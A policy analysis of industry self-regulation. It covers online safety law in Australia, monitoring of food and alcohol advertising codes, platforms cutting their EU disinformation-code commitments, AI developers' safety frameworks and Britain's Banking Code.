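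By 2026 the two rounds had produced 15 registered codes and two standards. The draft bill would replace them with a duty to ensure "a safe online environment" as far as is reasonably practicable. Companies would have to weigh how likely and serious a harm is, what they know about it, what they can do to prevent it, and how much those measures would cost and affect privacy. They would also have to assess their risks in writing at least once a year, keep each assessment for six years, and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days if she asks.

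For storage companies, the specific duty to detect known child abuse material would become part of this general duty. A company that has been detecting it since 2024 would struggle to argue that detection is not practicable, so the old standard could still matter as evidence. But the draft also exempts lawful private communications between consenting adults, and a system that searches for illegal messages has to check lawful ones too. If the exemption remains in the law, a court may have to decide whether it covers checking those lawful messages.

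The new law ends the industry's right to write the first draft. Under the September bill, the minister can add kinds of harmful material, exempt low-risk services and require companies to offer particular tools, such as controls over recommended content. The Commissioner can set requirements for risk assessments and complaint procedures. She can also publish guidelines to help companies, but breaking them is not itself an offence. The Commissioner therefore decides how companies must assess risk, but has less power than Rickard proposed to say what they must do about it. She can still order a company that appears to be breaching the duty to take specified action.

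Each company will write its own risk assessment and choose its own measures. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed in 1982, except that no agency has to approve the company's document before it takes effect. The regulator will usually discover a weak assessment only when it asks to see the assessment or something goes wrong. Once the duty takes effect, users will be able to sue companies that breach it. Courts can then define the duty, but only after a harm has occurred and someone has sued.

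DIGI, one of the six industry associations that oversaw the codes, told Reuters that the law "remains too vague", leaving businesses unclear how to comply, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the US ambassador made the same complaint about the law's definitions of harm. DIGI has an interest in weaker regulation, but its complaint has merit, because the registered codes gave companies more guidance on what to do than a duty to provide a safe environment does. Fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater, may also lead cautious companies to remove lawful material.

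Companies also have reason to hesitate before spending much on compliance because opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. That election would fall within about a year of the duty taking effect. If the law were repealed, Australia would have neither the duty nor the codes unless the new parliament also restored the old provisions.

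## Checking whether companies keep the code

Advertising is the easiest field in which to see how people check whether companies follow a code, because advertisements are public. Anyone with a recording can compare an advertisement with a code, but outsiders cannot inspect how an AI company guards its model weights. Researchers have made such comparisons for decades, mostly with codes on alcohol and on food marketed to children.

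Evaluators have to distinguish compliance, coverage and effect. Compliance is whether companies do what the text requires, coverage is whether the text applies to the conduct that matters, and effect is whether the harm falls. Suppose a code bans advertisements for sweets during cartoons. Every company might obey it while children see the same advertisements during evening talent shows. Even if those disappeared too, children might eat as many sweets as before.

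Companies can comply better with a code while the problem it addresses gets worse. Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, reviewed 96 publications and found that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had risen over time, even as companies complied better with the codes' limits on underage audiences. The limits help to explain this. According to *Harmful Marketing*, the US industry's codes rule out placements where more than 28.4% of the audience is underage. That is roughly the share of Americans under 21, so a company can advertise to an audience with the same age mix as the whole population, children included, without breaking the code.

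### A food pledge that companies kept

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, warned that advertising unhealthy food put children's health at risk. The food industry responded with the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, whose members promised to advertise only healthier products to children under 12. At first each company defined "healthier" for itself. Kellogg's limits per serving were 200 calories, 2 grams of saturated fat, 230 milligrams of sodium and 12 grams of added sugar (Medical Xpress, *Food industry achieved only baby steps to improve nutritional quality*, 2015). Anyone could check whether a cereal met these limits by reading the box.

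Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, compared food advertising on children's television before and after the pledge. They recorded one episode of every regularly scheduled children's programme on seven networks over ten weeks, collecting 625 food advertisements from 2007 and 354 from 2013. They sorted the products with a government scale that divides foods into "Go", "Slow" and "Whoa", where Whoa foods are high in calories, fat and added sugar. Every member had kept its promises, but 80.5% of the 2013 advertisements were for Whoa foods, compared with 79.4% in 2007.

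By a rough calculation, the members' loose definitions mattered much more than the companies outside the pledge in keeping the share of advertisements for Whoa foods at 80.5% in 2013. About 30% of that year's advertisements came from non-members, such as the pizza chain Chuck E. Cheese. Among members, 75% of advertisements were for Whoa foods, according to WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015). Members therefore contributed 52.5 of the 80.5 percentage points (0.70 × 75) and non-members the other 28, so about 93% of non-members' advertisements were for Whoa foods (28 ÷ 30). The total would have fallen only to 75% if every non-member had joined and advertised as the members did, but to 28% if the members had advertised no Whoa foods.

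Whoa advertisements in the sample fell from about 6.8 an hour in 2007 to 5.2 in 2013, as food advertisements overall fell from about 8.5 an hour to 6.4. Comparing percentages hides this improvement. Some members' promises not to advertise to children at all may have contributed, but two measurements six years apart cannot show the cause.

### Which foods, which programmes, which children

The initiative replaced the companies' own limits with shared ones in 2014 and revised them in 2020. Cereals may still contain 12 grams of added sugar per serving, which is 31% of a 39-gram serving. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, found that the median cereal on the initiative's list of approved products was also 31% added sugar. Companies seem to have formulated their cereals to contain as much sugar as the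 limit allows, though the data cannot prove it. The World Health Organization's European office recommends a sugar limit of 12.5% for cereals advertised to children.

Members can also choose which listed foods to advertise. In 2021, 99.8% of the members' advertisements that children saw on children's channels were for listed brands. Yogurt made up 53% of the listed foods but only 2% of the members' food advertisements that children saw, while cereal made up 13% of the list and 62% of the advertisements. Jensen and colleagues scored the foods from 0 to 100 on a British nutrition scale, under which foods scoring 62 or less cannot be advertised to children in the UK. The median listed food scored 68, but the median food in the advertisements that children saw scored 46. Anyone who checked only the list would have thought the pledge was working well. The 99.8% is also a generous estimate, because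 the data often identified the brand but not the product, and the researchers assumed that members advertised only the approved versions.

The definition of a children's programme matters even more. The pledge applies when children make up at least 30% of the audience, down from 35% originally. Suppose 300,000 children and 100,000 adults watch a cartoon, while 1 million children and 4 million adults watch a talent show. Children are 75% of the cartoon's audience but 20% of the talent show's, so the pledge covers only the cartoon, even though more than three times as many children watch the talent show.

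Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, used ratings from about 41,000 US households to estimate how many food advertisements an average child saw. These are the figures for ages six to 11, with the 35% threshold:

| Food advertisements seen per child per year | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| From all companies, on all programmes | 4,860 | 1,046 |
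| From pledge companies, on all programmes | 2,868 | 462 |
| From pledge companies, on children's programmes | 1,293 | 27 |
| Share of all food advertisements that the pledge covered | 27% | 3% |

A stricter definition of healthy food would now do little to reduce the number of advertisements for unhealthy food that children see. Of the 27 advertisements covered by the pledge that a child saw in 2022, five were for restaurants, whose food the researchers did not assess. About 11 of the other 22 (51%) were for products high in sugar, saturated fat, trans fat or sodium, by limits that US agencies proposed in 2011 and later abandoned. Across all programmes, a child saw 564 advertisements for food and drink other than restaurants, and about 386 of them (68.4%) were for products that exceeded those limits. If the pledge companies had advertised only products within the limits on the programmes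 that the pledge covers, the child would still have seen about 375.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped much either. Powell and colleagues found that 82% of the food advertisements this age group saw were on programmes where children made up less than 20% of the audience. They recommend restricting unhealthy food advertisements by time of day instead.

In the same table, members' advertisements on children's programmes fell by 98% and non-members' by 94.5%, mostly, it seems, because children were watching less television. At the non-members' rate, the members' figure would have fallen to about 72 a year rather than 27, so the pledge might account for 45 fewer advertisements per child a year. An industry report could cite the 98% fall alone, which would make the pledge seem more effective.

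Austria has the same gap. Its advertising industry's 2021 code restricts food advertisements immediately before, during and after programmes aimed at children under 12. In *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria*, Moll, Meidlinger and colleagues (2026) recorded 360 hours of television on five channels in December 2022 and found 1,548 food advertisements. Of these, 81.8% were for products that companies should not market to children under the World Health Organization's European model. Most channels showed no food advertisements during the early morning programmes for young children, but showed many after ten o'clock and the most in the evening, when children's viewing peaks. Companies could produce this pattern while fully obeying the code. However, chocolate and sweets were the largest category, and chocolate advertisements may be unusually common in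 the weeks before Christmas.

### Whether the harm falls

Fewer television advertisements benefit children only if they don't see the same products promoted elsewhere. Powell and colleagues cite estimates from other countries that children see between 1,560 and 2,461 food marketing messages a year on digital media. A monitor who counted only television would have recorded a steep fall in exposure while some of it was moving to phones.

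Exposure is also only a step towards harm. For alcohol, the obvious outcome to measure is how much people drink. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, found no sound evidence either way on whether self-regulated marketing affects consumption. There is more evidence on statutory bans. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, written for the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, reports that Norway's 1975 ban on marketing most alcoholic drinks was associated with 7.1% lower consumption. Other things changed in Norway too, but a ban has a clear scope and starting date, so researchers know where to look for a change.

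Evidence on codes is missing partly because monitoring is weak. In *Regulation of Alcohol Advertising in Australia* (2018), the legal scholar Belinda Reeve found that Australia's alcohol advertising code, known as the ABAC, lacked independent administration, systematic monitoring and meaningful sanctions. As a result, she said in the University of Sydney's *Alcohol marketing code failing to protect young people* (2018), it was "difficult, if not impossible" to measure any change in advertising that came from compliance. When an industry does not collect data on its code, it cannot show that the code works, and its critics will struggle to show that it has failed.

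### How the choice of checker changes the answer

In 2013 Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein published a systematic review of studies on children's exposure to unhealthy food advertising since governments and companies had begun to restrict it. Industry-sponsored reports found very high compliance with the voluntary codes, but independent, peer-reviewed studies found that exposure remained high in several countries. Both findings could be right, because the industry reports measured whether companies kept their own promises, while the independent studies measured what children saw.

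The food industry's 2020 monitoring of its pledge in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates found 100% adherence on television, in print and online, according to *Marketing of Food and Beverages to Children in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*. The pledge does not cover advertising in shops or sponsorship of children's activities.

Researchers disagree even about how well companies comply with alcohol codes, partly because they choose their samples differently. Noel and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of code violations, all of which found some. Five tested advertisements already picked out as likely violations and reported a violation rate of 100%. Twelve used random samples or examined every advertisement, and their rates ranged from 12.3% to 86% for television and from 0% to 52% for magazines. Two studies of television advertisements under the same Australian code reported rates of 12.3%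 and 46.2%.

The wording of the codes accounts for some of this spread. One team studying television in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK could not calculate a violation rate because the rules were not specific enough. Another found that the violation rate under a US beer code depended on how the researchers counted a violation. If a code bans advertisements that associate drinking with social success, people can disagree about whether a scene of friends laughing at a bar breaks the rule.

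### Waiting for complaints

Most advertising codes rely on complaints for enforcement. A viewer, a campaign group or a competitor writes to the industry's complaints body and says which rule it thinks an advertisement has broken. If a panel agrees, it usually asks the company to withdraw the advertisement.

Relying on complaints costs little, but it finds only the breaches that somebody notices and reports. *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* (Noel and Babor, 2016) gives figures from a drinks industry body, which identified 249 alcohol advertisements in 15 European countries that broke a code or a law in 2006. Only 50 of them, or one in five, had drawn a complaint, and the panels upheld 15 complaints. A regulator that counted only upheld complaints would have missed about 94% of these advertisements.

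Panels also reject complaints that look well founded. In 2004 and 2005, Australian researchers asked experts to identify alcohol advertisements that broke the code, then complained about 14 of them. The advertising standards board upheld none. In five EU countries, youth panels helped to identify advertisements that appealed to young people, and the national committees upheld five of the 47 complaints about such appeal. The experts and young people may have been too strict, but if they were right, the board and committees rejected nearly all the valid complaints. No neutral body had set a standard for deciding who was right.

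Competitors are often better than outsiders at holding companies to a code. Marin Institute, a campaign group, found that complaints to the US spirits industry's board were 12.7 times as likely to succeed if they came from inside the industry. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* reports that competitors made 40 of the 47 complaints under two Canadian codes over ten years. Companies know the rules, can afford lawyers and have good reason to report each other, but they have much less reason to complain about something they all do, such as advertising cereal during talent shows.

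Checking advertisements before they appear finds more problems than waiting for complaints. Canada introduced voluntary pre-clearance of alcohol advertisements in 1997. The next year, reviewers approved 44% of 5,200 advertisements unchanged, required changes to another 44%, and rejected 12%. Canadian complaints led to 24 decisions against advertisers in all of 2004.

### The British system and its legal backstop

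Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is a stronger version of the complaint system. Industry committees write the codes, and the industry funds the ASA through a levy. But at the time of Noel and Babor's review, about two-thirds of the 14 council members who ruled on complaints were independent of advertising. None of the 14 had a background in public health. The ASA also monitors advertisements without waiting for a complaint.

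The main advantage of the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is that the law supports its decisions. Ofcom handed the routine regulation of television and radio advertisements to the ASA in 2004, but a broadcaster's licence still requires it to follow the advertising code, and Ofcom can fine it or revoke the licence. For print, posters and the internet, the ASA publishes its rulings and can ask media owners to refuse an advertisement. If an advertiser persists, the ASA can refer it to Trading Standards, the officials who enforce consumer law. That law mainly covers misleading and unfair advertising, so the ASA has weaker legal support against an online advertisement that makes drinking look glamorous.

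A legal backstop makes companies obey rulings without making the rulings strict. The ASA reported that 99.7% of alcohol advertisements complied with the rules in 2009. Two independent studies in Noel and colleagues' review found violations in 86% of British television advertisements for alcohol and 74.1% of digital ones. The samples and years differ, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap. The most common violations in the television study were suggestions that alcohol makes people popular or has therapeutic qualities. Whether an advertisement suggests this is a matter of interpretation, and the ASA and the researchers probably interpreted the same code differently.

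### The industry's replies

Companies say they keep their codes, and the evidence often supports them. Kunkel and colleagues found full compliance with the food pledge, and independent studies of US magazines found that about 4% or fewer of the alcohol advertisements broke the industry's codes. Companies can also fairly object that some researchers fault them for breaking standards they never accepted. That objection is a reply to a charge of non-compliance, but not to the complaint that the standards are too low.

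The industry can also claim to respond to criticism. The US food initiative has tightened its nutrition limits and lowered its audience threshold, and since 2023 it has also covered 12-year-olds. In 2013, 95% of the members' food and drink advertisements that children aged six to 11 saw on children's programmes were for products high in sugar, fat or sodium. By 2022 the proportion had fallen to 51%. This is an improvement, although by then a child saw only about two dozen such advertisements from members a year.

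Another reply is that advertising matters little. The Austrian code describes food advertising as playing "a subordinate role" in overweight, a problem with many causes. If true, this is an argument against strict advertising laws, but it is not evidence that the code works.

The food industry cites little research to support self-regulation. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* examined food industry submissions to international consultations on preventing disease. Only two organisations cited peer-reviewed articles to support self-regulation or co-regulation. They made eight such citations in total, all to articles with industry funding or links. One article described an anti-obesity programme and did not set out to test whether it worked.

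The critics also have commitments, since many of these researchers favour statutory restrictions and Babor led two of the 19 studies that he later helped to review. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) describes several studies in which companies that had signed a code advertised more unhealthy food than companies that had not. The companies that sign are often the largest advertisers, however, so the difference may reflect their size more than the effect of the code.

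### A checklist for monitoring a code

1. **Independent sampling.** Someone whom the companies do not pay or appoint should choose what to examine, either at random or by recording everything in a set period. The sample should include companies that have not signed, to show what would have happened without the code. Complaints can supplement the sample but cannot replace it.

2. **Published data.** The monitor should publish the counts behind each percentage, broken down by company type and medium. The calculation that the food pledge affects about 11 advertisements in 386 is possible only because Powell and colleagues printed their full tables.

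3. **Definitions fixed in advance.** Before collecting any data, the monitor should write down what counts as a breach, an unhealthy product and a child audience, preferably using definitions from a body that doesn't sell the product. Two people should judge each case separately and report how often they agree. Where a threshold is disputed, the monitor should give the result for several. The definitions should also stay the same from year to year. Austria's 2014 study grouped foods differently from the 2022 one, which makes it hard to tell whether the 2021 code changed the mix of products.

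4. **Outcome measures.** The code's drafters and the regulator should agree at the start on what ought to fall, and measure it before the code takes effect. For a food code, this could be the number of advertisements for unhealthy products that a child sees across all media, followed by what children eat. The number of signatories and the percentage of promises kept are worth publishing, but neither can stand in for an outcome.

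## Rewriting a code after it takes effect

When monitoring shows that a code is failing, somebody still has to rewrite it, and companies can use the rewrite to ask for weaker commitments. In June 2022, signatories of the EU's code on disinformation replaced its vague 2018 text with a much more exact one. By January 2025, the large platforms still in the code had withdrawn from almost a third of the measures they had accepted. AI developers have also both tightened and loosened their safety frameworks, though each company can rewrite its own without anyone else's agreement.

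### The Commission's review of the 2018 code

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credited the 2018 code with some gains. Platforms had opened searchable libraries of political advertisements in the EU for the first time, and Facebook carried about 444,000 such advertisements between March and September 2019.

The officials traced many of the failures to the code's wording. Only Facebook wrote the definition of issue-based advertising that the signatories had promised, so the platforms disclosed different things. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, but the platforms gave such figures for the whole world, and the Commission could not tell what they meant for Europe.

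The signatories also never managed to engage an outside organisation to review their annual reports, as they had promised. Twitter had declined two of the commitments from the start, including the one to invest in technology that favours authoritative information.

The pandemic then exposed a gap in the code's coverage, as conspiracy theories about COVID-19 spread in early 2020 on TikTok, which did not sign until June. The review partly repeated the Sounding Board's 2018 criticism but added a year of evidence and a list of specific gaps. The Transparency Centre's *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* explains that the Commission published guidance on how to fill them in May 2021.

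### One commitment in 2018 and 2022

The signatories presented the new code on 16 June 2022. It had 44 commitments, 128 measures and 34 signatories (Pingen, 2022, *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Most measures specify what a company must describe in its reports and which figures it must supply.

The rules on fake accounts show the difference. In commitment 5 of the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, companies promised "clear policies regarding identity and the misuse of automated bots" and promised to enforce them in the EU. The 2022 code replaced this with commitment 14, quoted below from the European Union's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), which changed only the preamble and some technical details.

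| Test | 2018, commitment 5 | 2022, commitment 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each company that accepted the commitment | Each company that accepted the commitment |
| What do they do? | Adopt and enforce "clear policies" on identity and bots | Adopt and enforce policies that address eight listed practices, such as impersonation and buying fake engagement, and agree a shared list of tactics with other signatories |
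| To what threshold? | None | None |
| By when? | No date | Six months after signing, with the shared list updated every year |
| What evidence shows it? | An annual report that "may" cover it | Reports every six months from the largest platforms, with the number of cases in each member state and the views before and after the company acted |

The successor passes four of the five tests, while the original passed one or two. An outsider could now ask how many impersonation cases a platform found in Poland and how many people saw the posts first. But the commitment sets no figure that counts as failure, so a platform that let ten million people see a fake account's posts would meet it as fully as one that let a thousand see them, provided both reported the number.

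The drafters also left some work unfinished, as they had in 2018. One indicator of how far fake accounts reach genuine users still has the words "once available" in square brackets. Another applies only where a platform can calculate the required estimate.

### Why the 2022 text was more exact

Compared with 2018, the drafters had more time, the Commission had given them guidance, many more organisations took part, and a statute was on its way.

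Extra time alone probably made little difference. After finishing the 2018 code, the platforms had another year to define issue-based advertising, but most did not. The revisers had 13 months after the guidance came out, but also much clearer instructions on what to write.

In 2020 Commission officials complained that commitment 5 of the original code was too narrow because disinformation campaigns also used account takeovers, hack-and-leak operations, impersonation, deep fakes, fake engagement and influencers. Commitment 14 of the rewritten code lists all of these, some in the same words. The industry was still signing its own code, but the Commission had written part of the list.

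Fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups joined the revision too. Platforms committed to cover every EU country and language with fact-checking and to pay fact-checkers fairly, so the fact-checkers had a financial interest in the fact-checking chapter. Such groups could only comment on a draft in 2018, but they signed the 2022 text alongside the platforms.

The statute was the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which legislators adopted four months after the new code came out. It obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those linked to disinformation. The drafters meant the code to become a code of conduct under the DSA, so that a platform could cite its participation as one way of meeting this duty. As in Segerson and Miceli's model, a nearly certain law should have made companies willing to promise more. All four changes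 came together, so the EU's experience cannot show how much each contributed.

### The platforms withdraw

Twitter, later renamed X, signed the 2022 code but left it in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. To leave, it only had to notify the other participants. The DSA still applied to the company, but it lost a ready-made way of showing compliance.

The other large platforms stayed but reduced their commitments as the code was being converted into a code of conduct. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services endorsed the conversion on 13 February 2025, with effect from 1 July. After conversion, independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms kept the commitments they had accepted. The preamble, as the signatories amended it in October 2024, let each company submit a revised list of commitments with its request for conversion,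 so companies could choose what the auditors would examine.

Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the lists that 11 services from Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed in 2022 and 2025. The group, a non-profit that had signed the code, counted 132 measures that a service could accept.

| Part of the code | Average accepted, 2022 | Average accepted, 2025 | Change |
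|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Where advertisements appear | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Manipulative behaviour | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |
| Total | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The total understates the loss because many of the measures that companies kept concern meetings, reports and the code's website. Excluding those, the average number of measures fell 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. Microsoft made the deepest cuts, from 99 measures to 47 for LinkedIn and from 75 to 33 for its search engine, Bing. Facebook cut its measures from 112 to 96.

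Some of the cuts are easier to defend than others. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they did not need the measures on political advertising because they ban such advertisements or were about to. Democracy Reporting International answers that a ban also needs enforcement, and that political actors had evaded TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. Excluding the political measures, the average still fell by 28%. Every platform also dropped the commitment to set up and fund an independent body to vet researchers who want sensitive data. Part of that commitment had become redundant because the DSA has its own rules on researchers' access.

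LinkedIn's reasons are harder to accept. It withdrew from fact-checking, saying the measures were out of proportion to its risks, but its own 2024 risk assessment rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed fact-checkers among its remedies. It also left the commitments on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and overly vague terms. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, since an auditor needs a definite standard. But Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, helped negotiate those terms and could have proposed clearer ones.

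Google's global affairs president, Kent Walker, told the Commission in a letter quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that fact-checking "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services". Meta, which had announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, kept most of its fact-checking commitments but said it would review them. TikTok kept some of its own on condition that similar platforms did the same, so another platform's withdrawal could lead TikTok to withdraw too.

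Measures on manipulative behaviour, the section that contains commitment 14, survived best. Their precision may have helped, because platforms already counted fake accounts and could pass an audit on them. Platforms also have commercial reasons to remove spam and fake accounts. Bing nevertheless withdrew from nearly all of these measures.

### What evaluators found

Platforms had not fully kept their 2022 commitments even before dropping them. *But did they really?*, a study of the first reports under the new code in early 2023, found only partial compliance and figures that were often missing or unreliable.

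*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) examined eight of the code's commitments over the first half of 2024 for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. Two reviewers assessed whether each service's report was complete and checked its claims against outside sources where they could. They gave four companies a total of 32 ratings, of which four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft was rated low on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer note that its services carry different risks from those of the other companies.

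They also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about how useful the platforms' efforts were. The answers often differed from the compliance ratings. The experts rated Meta's support for researchers "excellent", but its compliance with the three research commitments was partial or low. The survey measured the opinions of people who work with platforms, some of whom may have judged a company by its best-known programme.

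Google earned its only two high ratings for working with fact-checkers and building their work into its services. Six months after the period under review, it withdrew from both commitments. Because a company can leave a commitment it has complied with well, good results in one report are weak evidence of good results in the next.

*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a review by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, concludes that Google's YouTube never took real steps to fulfil its fact-checking commitments. YouTube had once reported agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that worked in countries such as Myanmar and Brazil. Microsoft had cited a single news agency subscription 41 times in one report. A company can complete every part of a detailed template and still mislead, so independent checking matters as much as the wording. The network's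 members stand to gain from contracts with platforms, but anyone can compare these claims with the published reports.

If YouTube was doing so little, users lost less from its withdrawal than the dropped commitments suggest. Google Search, by contrast, used to show summaries of fact-checks beside some results, and by Google's own count these appeared more than 120 million times every six months in the EU. In June 2025, five months after leaving the commitments, Google announced that it would stop showing them. It might have stopped anyway, but by then it no longer had to justify the change under the code.

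Google and YouTube also wrote "not subscribed" in their reports for the second half of 2024, when EFCSN says most of the commitments still applied to them. They thus used their exit in January 2025 as an excuse for not reporting on the previous year.

The DSA audits add an outside check, but they have two weaknesses. Auditors examine only the commitments a company has accepted, so a platform that abandons the commitments it is failing can expect a better result. Each company also gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and according to the code's preamble, these are expected to differ between companies. If the auditor finds a failure, the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the platforms' risk assessments and audits as legalistic,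 lengthy and often hard to understand, and built a search tool so that outsiders could compare them.

Meanwhile the number of signatories grew from 34 in June 2022 to 42 in February 2025. In October 2026 the French group QuotaClimat became the first specialist in climate information to join, as Torrente (2026) reports in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*. The largest platforms were promising less while the number of signatories grew, so that growth doesn't show that the code was getting stronger.

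### A deadline for AI safety frameworks

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next international AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model at all.

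The promise to publish passes the five tests because anyone can check whether a document was published by a given date, but the promise about risk does not, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories published a framework, about half of them in the two weeks before the summit deadline. This resembles the last-minute agreements in the bargaining experiments and suggests that the deadline prompted slow companies to publish. The deadline cannot explain the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all published first versions before the Seoul summit. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The eight companies that did not publish a framework faced no penalty.

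The documents were not very specific. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the weakness came from companies lacking practices that their competitors already used. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on risk and did not say what capability would make the company pause development. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a low score does not show that a company is careless in practice.

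Companies have since both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

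### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

The company mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It added that some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced states, may be beyond any single company, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the danger of a catastrophe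 serious.

Critics replied that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that causes alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, and it rests on the same free-riding problem that can prevent an industry from agreeing on a code. It supports a promise to pause if others do, or a law that binds everyone. It is a weaker reason to let the company judge for itself whether the remaining condition is met, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic has a significant lead. The revision weakened the policy on pausing but may have strengthened it on disclosure, since the promised reports could give outsiders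 more evidence than they had before.

### Who may change a promise, and on what grounds

The direction of a revision depends partly on rules that the drafters settle at the start.

| Question | 2018 disinformation code | Code of conduct, 2025 | Anthropic's safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may amend the text? | All signatories together | A task-force of signatories and public bodies, by consensus | Anthropic's board |
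| Can a company drop one commitment? | Yes, by giving notice | Yes, after discussing it with the task-force | Yes, by amending the policy |
| Must it give public reasons? | No | Yes | It publishes a record of changes |

A consensus rule makes a code's text hard to loosen, but also hard to tighten. The rule protects very little when a company can still drop individual commitments. The wording of the disinformation code hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, so comparing the two versions would not have shown that companies had withdrawn from commitments. A monitor has to track what each company has accepted as well as what the text requires.

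The duty to give reasons was of some use to critics. Because LinkedIn had to explain itself, Democracy Reporting International could compare LinkedIn's explanation with its risk assessment and show that they conflicted. EFCSN could point out that the code lets a company decline a commitment that is not relevant to its service, but does not mention proportionality as a ground. However, the task-force could only discuss a withdrawal, not refuse it.

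The Commission had more leverage. It published the platforms' reduced lists on 22 January 2025, and could have declined to endorse the code until companies restored some commitments or gave better reasons. It endorsed the code three weeks later. As in 2018, it had no replacement ready. Under the DSA it can still ask a platform to show that its alternative measures work as well as the ones it dropped, but the platform bears that burden only if the Commission asks.

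A stricter rule could let companies add commitments at once but make them wait, say, six months before dropping one. They would have to report on it and face an audit in the meantime. For an AI developer, the old policy could continue to apply to any model already in training, so that the company couldn't relax a threshold just as it was about to cross it. But companies would probably promise less under such a rule. The platforms might never have accepted an average of 77 measures in 2022 if they had expected trouble dropping them.

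## Turning a voluntary code into binding rules

Companies cannot withdraw from a commitment once it is law, so a regulator may want to convert a code that companies are leaving or that too few ever joined. British regulators replaced most of a banking code with binding rules in 2009, and did the same with a code on payment scams in 2024. Australia passed a law in 2020 that allows parts of a financial code to become enforceable, but five years later no approved code had any such part. Currency traders still follow a voluntary code. The drafters of these codes had a year or more, so the codes also show how industries write without a tight deadline.

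### Britain's Banking Code

In 1990 the British government accepted a committee's proposal that banks write a code on how they treat personal customers. The code took effect in March 1992, and the industry revised it every few years until 2008. Banks that subscribed promised to deal with customers fairly and reasonably, explain their products and charges, help people move accounts, and be sympathetic to those in financial difficulty. The industry-funded Banking Code Standards Board checked whether they kept these promises.

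After two years of drafting and several revisions, the text was fairly specific, and some critics thought it was too specific. The Global Treasurer's *The New Regime for Regulation of Retail Business Banking* (2009) lists prescribed rules among the code's weaknesses, as the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, preferred general principles. It also says the code did not focus on good outcomes for consumers and the Board could not impose fines.

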